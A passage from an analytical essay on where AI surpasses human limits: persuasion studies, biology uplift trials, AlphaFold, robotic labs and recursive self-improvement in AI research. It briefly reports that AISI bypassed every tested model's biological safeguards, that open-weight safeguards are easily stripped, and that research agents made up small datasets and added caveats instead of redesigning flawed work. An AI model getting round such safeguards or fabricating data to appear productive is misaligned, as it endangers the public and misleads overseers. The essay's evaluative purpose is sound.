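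The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran another version of the experiment in which AI had to roughly match the debaters' message length and writing time. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

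Slowing the AI down also cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinions. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the number of claims by itself, so they cannot say whether each claim adds to the effect or whether a long list simply looks convincing.

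This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They said the main human weakness was speed, and AI limited to human speed was no more persuasive than a well-prepared debater. But they also thought speed rarely mattered outside areas like chess, and here it accounts for AI's whole measured lead. A campaign has no reason to give up that lead by slowing its AI down.

Making claims faster should bring diminishing returns. Tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 added about four points. The researchers fitted a logarithmic line, which implies that another four points would take another tripling, to over 100 claims in a 14-minute chat. A reader would have to absorb about eight claims a minute, and the gains may well level off before then.

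### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people gave new ratings 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2.4.

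So the headroom in persuasion looks several times smaller when measured after months instead of minutes. A two-point shift could still decide a close election, but a campaign would have to get very many people to sit through a long political chat. People may also talk to the same AI system repeatedly, and nobody knows whether that would preserve the effect or add to it.

### Acting against self-interest

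People give up nothing when they change their opinion about a policy, so the first three experiments do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In the fourth, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI conversations nor the canvasser conversations had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

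This is good evidence that AI can out-persuade professionals when the goal is to get someone to act, but poor evidence about whether it can persuade people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier test in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. The new test has the same weakness, with a twentieth of the money at stake. Someone who gives 21 pence to a children's charity after hearing about it may be doing what they want.

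*AI is Not Normal Technology* offers more serious cases, including suicides linked to chatbots and a man who may have tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II at a chatbot's urging. If the chatbots did influence these people, the cases show that a machine can contribute to terrible decisions, but not whether it was more persuasive than a trained person would have been, which is what the prediction is about.

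Nobody appears to have run that comparison, so the prediction about self-interest remains untested. Researchers cannot ethically talk people into ruin, but they could offer participants a choice between two sums of money and have an AI or a professional salesperson argue for the smaller one. The broader idea that human persuaders are near the limit has failed for short text conversations with strangers. Human fraudsters already talk people out of their savings, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a shortage of workers has limited such schemes. An AI system only as persuasive as an ordinary fraudster would remove that constraint.

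## Biology and chemistry, where progress waits for experiments

Misuse of biology or chemistry could do far more harm than a break-in at one company, but testing ideas in these fields can be slow. A biologist may have to wait days for cells to grow, and then learn only that something went wrong, while a persuader can start a new conversation within minutes of a failed one. If AI can reach the limit quickly only where it can practise at the speed of a computer, this area should be relatively safe for a while.

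### AlphaFold and its 170,000 examples

AI's best-known success in biology, predicting the shapes of proteins, came fast, which seems to contradict the claim that progress waits for experiments. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape strongly affects what the protein does. Determining one shape in the laboratory can take years and equipment worth millions of dollars, according to *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020). A contest called CASP, held every two years since 1994, tests whether anyone can predict the shapes instead. It uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have just determined, so contestants cannot look up the answers.

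CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of a protein's amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right place. DeepMind's AlphaFold led the 2018 contest with a score just short of 60, according to MobiHealthNews' *DeepMind AI's protein folding prediction achieves unprecedented accuracy*. In 2020 a redesigned version had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins and, according to DeepMind (2020), 87.0 on the hardest ones. The 2018 score seems to be for the hardest proteins only, so the fairer comparison is a rise of about 27 points in two years.

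Scores much above 90 mean little, because the contest treats the laboratory's structure as correct and laboratories make errors too. A score of around 90 informally counts as competitive with experiments, according to John Moult, a founder of CASP whom DeepMind cites. If the prediction's typical error is m, the laboratory's is l, and the two are independent, the typical gap between the two structures is

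√(m² + l²).

AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from the measured structures by 1.6 ångströms, about the width of an atom. If the laboratory measurements were themselves off by 1 ångström, AlphaFold's own error would be about 1.25, and even a perfect predictor would seem to be off by 1. So the limit AlphaFold approached in 2020 was the accuracy of the experiments, and only better experiments could show whether a program had passed it.

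MIRI lists protein structure among the tasks in which AI reached the level of top professionals and surpassed it almost immediately. That is true of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, but people had never relied on prediction alone. Their best method was to measure the shape experimentally, and AlphaFold's predictions came close to matching the accuracy of those measurements.

AlphaFold could make this jump because the experiments it needed had already been done. DeepMind trained it for a few weeks on about 170,000 known protein structures. If each had taken one person just a year to determine, the collection would represent 170,000 years of work. No program can produce true protein structures by playing against itself, the way AlphaZero produced its training games. Where no comparable collection exists, someone has to do the experiments before an AI system can make similar progress.

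### Designing and making

A program can also propose molecules that nobody has made. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes how researchers in 2022 used a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. In under six hours, the program generated tens of thousands of candidates. Some were known chemical weapons, and the program predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them. They published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

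The study showed how easily someone can redirect such a program. It did not establish that the new molecules are toxic, because nobody tested them, and even a fairly accurate program makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose that 1% of 40,000 candidate medicines would work, and that a program judges 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones correctly. It recommends 360 medicines that work and 3,960 that don't. Only one in 12 of the recommended medicines works, and the company has to make and test them to find out which.

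Having a design is also only one step towards a weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes a long path with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. A hypothetical project with five stages and a one in five chance of getting through each would succeed about once in 3,100 attempts. If AI made one stage certain, the project would still succeed only once in 625 attempts. But if AI doubled the chance at every stage, it would succeed about once in 98. So it matters a great deal whether AI helps only with information or also with the practical work.

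Many biologists doubt that AI helps much with the practical work, because so much of their skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and can't fully write it down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn as apprentices. Even transferring a small amount of liquid between containers depends on speed, angle and the feel of the material, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right.

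### A trial with 153 novices

The best test of this view is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. They told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

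The main outcome was completing three core tasks. The table compares the result with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial and with what biologists and skilled forecasters predicted. The last row covers only one of the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core tasks, forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
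| Core tasks, actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells, actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but the trial had only nine successes and could easily have missed a difference. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI had truly doubled the odds of success.

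After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices succeed without AI, between 7% and 26% would succeed with it. The results are compatible with AI slightly reducing success or more than doubling it, but they make a fivefold gain very unlikely for those models.

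Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. An earlier and much smaller pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), started from the similar premise that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge.

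### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. How often this happened matters for future models, because developers can correct a model's mistakes more easily than they can give its users hands-on skill.

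Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from RAND and the nonprofit SecureBio. For one task that participants had to plan before doing anything by hand, they found from the notebooks that only 29 people in the AI group had used a plan that could have worked. In the original analysis, 56 had seemed to plan correctly but only 12 completed the task, so poor manual skill had looked like the main obstacle.

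The success rate for the practical part was therefore 41% (12 out of 29), rather than the apparent 21% (12 out of 56). If all 60 people who asked for materials had worked from a good plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a good plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that better advice alone could have raised the success rate considerably.

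Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of those newer models, so their effect on novices is unknown. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026). Developers release new models much faster than that, so laboratory evidence about AI will usually describe models that have already been replaced.

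### Why AI does so much better on paper

The same generation of models looked far more impressive on written tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models first beat biologists with doctorates on the institute's open-ended questions in early 2024. The best models later scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, which works out to about 83% against the experts' 44%.

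AISI also found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable laboratory instructions, compared with people who had only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success rises by less than 4.7 times. For example, if 20% of people succeed without AI, their odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a 54% chance of success, which is 2.7 times as high as without AI.

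This result is consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues, because the two measured different things. AISI's participants had to write instructions. The novices in the trial had to find the right instructions, notice when the model was wrong, and then carry the instructions out, and a failure at any step made the whole attempt fail.

Novices get much less out of a model than it can do alone, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, according to the Hindustan Times article. Recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Some of the gap is because some of these models were newer than the ones the novices used. But a novice often doesn't know which details to mention or which answer to distrust, so a model that does well alone can still give poor help.

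The two sources disagree on whether people who used AI more were more successful. In AISI's laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they managed to grow cells. Neither finding settles whether heavier use helps, since keen participants may ask more questions and also work harder, while stuck participants may ask more questions because they are failing. AISI reports no numbers for this comparison, so I put more weight on the published trial by Hong and colleagues.

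### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's safety policy sets one threshold, CB-1, for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

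Slow experiments offer more protection against novel weapons than against known ones. A novel weapon would require going beyond what anyone has done, and nobody can be sure that a new design works without making and testing it. For a known weapon, AI only has to bring a less skilled person closer to what some experts can already do, which doesn't require exceeding human ability.

Most published trials have studied novices. Experts may benefit more from the same model because they can spot its errors and already have the manual skills. On planning tasks in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even their best plans were not fully workable. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent trial with experts in a laboratory.

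There is already some evidence that AI can design new biology that works. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had helped compose complete genomes, 16 of which became functioning viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers learned which designs worked by building them.

It is also hard to say how much a given improvement in laboratory skills would add to the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and thought this result would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement, but it reflects the other barriers that Guerra described.

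### Fast searches, slow answers

AI has already sped up the parts of biology that involve only reading and computing. In September 2026 Anthropic had 950 agents search a huge collection of DNA sequences. After 21 hours they had picked out 3,500 enzymes of one type, and one agent had noticed an unusual pattern of DNA next to the gene for one of them. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

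The company suspected that it had found a new way to edit genes. But its researchers had not determined what the sequences do, and an outside geneticist pointed out that the results did not demonstrate gene editing. A biologist in Copenhagen, who had used Claude extensively in his doctoral research, said that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. The search took a day, but even if the discovery was entirely new, only experiments could show what the sequences do.

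Choosing what to test is another problem. A doctoral student working on cancer asked Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates hypotheses, for ways to attack a particular protein. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which her laboratory had never considered. But Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) reports that she and a colleague had first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had understood the question backwards. It also reports that when she asked again weeks later for strategies that fit the time and budget of a doctorate, the system found none that were viable.

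### Laboratories run by robots

Automated laboratories could shorten the wait for experiments. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and asked the model to find a cheaper way to make a standard test protein. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, software checked that the robots could prepare them, and the robots ran the reactions and sent back the measurements. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

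In six rounds over six months, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. The cost of the protein fell 40%, from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422. Few human teams could test so many mixtures by hand, but AlphaZero played about 1,360 games a second, so it would have finished 36,000 games in under half a minute.

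The rounds matter more than the number of mixtures. More robots could test more mixtures at once, but GPT-5 could learn only when results came back, which happened six times. This task was also unusually quick for biology because the reactions took place without living cells. A new medicine has to be tested in animals and people, and robots can't make side effects appear sooner.

It is also unclear how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reports that people chose the problem and set the limits on the model's experiments. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 gained data analysis tools and internet access, which let it read the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. Ginkgo's staff also switched to better ingredients in that round. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty does not expect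 biology ever to do without laboratory experiments, though her company sells them.

Better simulations could eventually replace some of these experiments, as AlphaFold replaced some measurements of protein shapes. Robots might help build such simulations by producing large, consistent datasets much faster than people did. The 150,000 data points from the Ginkgo project nearly match the number of structures AlphaFold learned from, although they all concern one narrow question and each holds far less information. If companies automate many kinds of experiment this way, the next advance like AlphaFold may not need decades of preparation.

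### Controlling information and materials

Developers try to stop their models from giving dangerous help, with mixed results. AISI bypassed the biological safeguards of every system it tested. This took an expert about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. RAND found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap, and that these models were nearly as capable as the best closed ones.

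RAND therefore recommends several layers of defence. Besides limiting access to information, it wants companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and authorities to detect misuse early and be able to trace an attack. In November 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on such safeguards and on new medicines, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

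Making a biological weapon requires materials and equipment, and other people can monitor or refuse the sale of these, whereas breaking into a computer network may require only a computer. Automated laboratories could do the delicate work for a customer who lacks the skill. But a company that runs experiments for others can check each order before the experiment starts, while the developer of an open-weight model can't control what people do with their copies.

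## AI research, which could speed up the other areas

A program that gets better at AI research can help build successors that are better at mathematics, network intrusion or designing experiments, whereas one that gets better at chess is useful only for chess. Better AI research therefore raises what anyone can achieve in those other areas with the same computing power and data. AISI's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 warns that faster AI research could lead sooner to the abilities needed for cyber attacks and biological misuse. People might then have too little time to measure those abilities and test safeguards against them.

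Experts disagree about how likely this is. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a workshop the center held in July 2025. Some experts there thought automated research could produce a dramatic acceleration, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### When the loop speeds up

Some people worry that each round of recursive self-improvement (RSI) will come faster than the last. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

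In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show why this does not follow. New methods tend to get harder to find, so research speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty does. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency. When efficiency doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability.

Suppose that efficiency, A, rises at a rate proportional to Aᵉ, where the exponent e combines the help from better AI with the growing difficulty. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1−e) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

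| e | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |

If e stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would occur within about three and a half years. This is impossible, because e must fall as software approaches its limit. But e could exceed 1 for a while. Progress would then keep getting faster even if nobody added researchers or computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

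In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the equivalent of e has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI could be an exception because its products, unlike tractors, can do research that helps develop the next ones.

An improvement in AI also takes time to make research more productive, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for this delay. For example, a new training method doesn't speed up further research until someone has trained a model with it and started using that model for research.

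### One task and the whole job

Anthropic gives each new model a miniature research problem in which it must speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while the code still passes fixed correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

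In 11 months, Anthropic's models went from slightly below that human result to 13 times above it. This rapid gain continued well beyond human level. According to a footnote, however, the figure should not be read as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already using half of the chips' capacity can become at most twice as fast.

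The task also leaves out much of a researcher's job. Anthropic sets the goal in advance and measures success by speed, whereas a researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Anthropic tested part of this judgement using 129 moments when its researchers took a detour in their work that later proved unhelpful. Models received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's proposal as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

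The selection favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the models' judgement is improving than that it matches the researchers' judgement.

In a more ambitious experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer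 cleanly to full-size models.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the whole research process. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper, with $3,000 for using the model, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. The original papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

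The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders considered both papers clear rejections, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like those of the original authors, then discarded them after tests on small datasets, some of which they had made up. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget.

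The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. When the team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not outdo people in forecasting. Still, the scores were so far below the standard for acceptance that a slightly kinder grader would probably have rejected the papers too.

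AI improved enormously on the training-code task, where it had checkable feedback, but it struggled to judge whether a piece of research was any good. How much this weakness slows AI research depends on how much of the work requires such judgement. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, agents with mediocre judgement could still speed up most of the work.

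### The bottleneck arithmetic

Speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If half the work becomes 52 times as fast, the whole becomes only 1.96 times as fast. Anthropic has already met a bottleneck of this kind, because its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

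Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure seems to suit the formula. If that 26% took no time, the other 74% would still take as long as before, and the whole would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

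But the 26% differs from the share p in the formula. It comes from a scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The supervision takes time, as does any computing the task needs, so the real gain would be smaller than 1.35.

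Claude also helps with much of the work that it does not lead, which pushes the gain up. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and at AL3 AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. If AI made 26 of every 100 hours of work go ten times as fast, made another 64 hours go twice as fast and left the last 10 unchanged, the work would take 44.6 hours. That would be 2.2 times as fast, even though AI would still lead only 26% of the work.

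AI also changes which work people choose to do. For this reason, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 software fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes would raise AI's share of the work without having saved anyone four years.

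Anthropic's other figures are also hard to convert into research speed. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget is spent on machines. These records could show which parts of the work still slow down the rest.

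### Two years of progress in one

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. It then gave METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, 11 weeks inside the company to check.

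On 5 November, METR reported that the test scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The scores included those of three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

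80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is just short of Anthropic's threshold, but METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, so AI's contribution could fall on either side.

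This is the best available evidence that the feedback loop already has a substantial effect. But the scores cover only abilities that are easy to measure, and they are based on Anthropic's own version of a public index. Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning for the 80% estimate from the public report, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement to tell a feedback loop from a year of fast progress with other causes.

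Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported much larger gains, saying that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, had warned that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Even if the answers were accurate, the company's research could have sped up much less. If staff work took half the research time and waiting for computers took the other half, making the staff's work 12 times as fast would make the research only about 1.85 times as fast.

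METR nonetheless saw no evidence of bottlenecks significant enough to prevent further progress. A bottleneck can slow research without stopping it, and a company can sometimes reduce it. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed code for bugs before human engineers accept it, which leaves reviewers with less work.

Other companies have made similar claims without comparable outside checks. According to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in November for its ability to improve AI. Neither claim includes a measured speed-up.

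### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Research can be twice as fast as before without continuing to accelerate. In the table of doublings above, a one-time gain would shorten every entry in a row, but the doublings would get steadily shorter only if e were above 1. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues tried to estimate whether e is above 1.

They start from the historical record, in which algorithmic efficiency tripled each year while research effort (researchers and computing combined) also roughly tripled. A steady pace has therefore required effort to double each time efficiency doubled. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency has to produce AI that at least doubles research effort, without new hires or chips.

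To check this against real models, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would therefore have to increase research effort by about 15%, which compounds to roughly a doubling over 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would have been self-sustaining if switching to the newer model had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

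They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about half, so the loop would slow down and stop unless people kept adding staff and computing power.

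The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. The true figure could be below 9% because staff probably overestimated their productivity, and because a gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by a smaller proportion, since experiments also need computers. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise in the return per point, which Cunningham and colleagues believe is increasing.

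METR's November report adds to that suspicion. The twelvefold productivity gain was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold, assuming that the staff's answers are accurate and that productivity can be treated as research effort. Either assumption could be wrong, so the report does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining, but it does make the September estimate look out of date.

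### How far could better software go?

Even a strong loop would end quickly if AI software were already close to its limit. A thousandfold gain in efficiency is about ten doublings, which would take about three years and four months in the table's fastest case, where e is 1.5. If only a fourfold gain were possible, the acceleration would end in less than two years and have far smaller effects.

Researchers at Forethought think the limit is far off, partly because people learn so efficiently. A twenty-year-old has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, while developers train language models on trillions. So a much more efficient way of learning must exist, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best one possible. This suggests that software could become many times more efficient before reaching any fundamental limit. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people also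 learn from sight and touch and inherit a brain that evolution has already shaped.

Past progress also suggests that the limit is far off. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. This cannot show how much progress remains, though, and some components have much less room to improve than the whole. Improving only some components soon stops helping. If two necessary parts of a training run each use half the computing, eliminating all the computing used by one only doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI makes rapid progress on the components it is good at improving and then stalls until it can improve the rest.

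The most important objection is that researchers have to test new ideas by training models, and a shortage of chips can delay those tests however many ideas AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Nobody has reliably measured how far extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried in 2025, but their results were inconclusive.

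Better methods may also need more chips before they pay off. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that they raised efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest training runs but only 1.5 in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a model in which ability equals

min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone buys more chips. The real relationship is probably less strict. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale simply because companies were building ever larger models, and they might find different ones if chips were scarce.

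The other objection is that researchers, human or artificial, make the easy improvements first. The calculation of the 15% threshold already allows for improvements getting harder at the rate seen in the past, but the difficulty could rise faster as AI uses up the ideas that are easy to test.

Money can ease the shortage of chips. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power to develop the next generation of AI. This feedback loop is slower than the one through software because it depends on factories, power stations and public consent. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

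### Which areas would speed up first?

Faster AI research would not speed up every task area equally. Cunningham and colleagues think that progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities than across the board in the near term. They expect this mainly in tasks that a computer can check, such as software development, games and mathematics. A computer can also check whether a network intrusion worked, and gains in that area could cause immediate harm.

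Laboratory biology would gain less at first. Better models could give a novice sounder advice or search more DNA sequences, but researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow. Anthropic likewise says that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A speedup in AI research could still spread to other areas if AI discovered, for example, a way to learn from far fewer examples, because fewer experiments might then be enough.

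People trying to prevent harm could also use the faster models, but only if they get enough of the computing power. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing for AI research and development to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, about 12% of the computing went to safety. If the pace of progress doubles, a safety team that used to have a year between two levels of ability has six months, so it must test twice as fast to keep up.

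## What made some areas fast and others slow

The table compares the seven areas, with forecasting and persuasion on separate rows because their limits differ. "Time per trial" is how long it takes to find out whether one attempt worked.

| Area | Kind of limit | Headroom above people | Checkable feedback | Time per trial | Adapting opponent | Speed of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers and poker | Optimal solution, computed | Small | Yes | Seconds or less | Yes, within fixed rules | 6 to 11 years from human level to solution |
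| Chess and Go | Optimal solution, unknown | Large in Go, unclear in chess | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Yes, within fixed rules | Hours to days of training, after decades of research |
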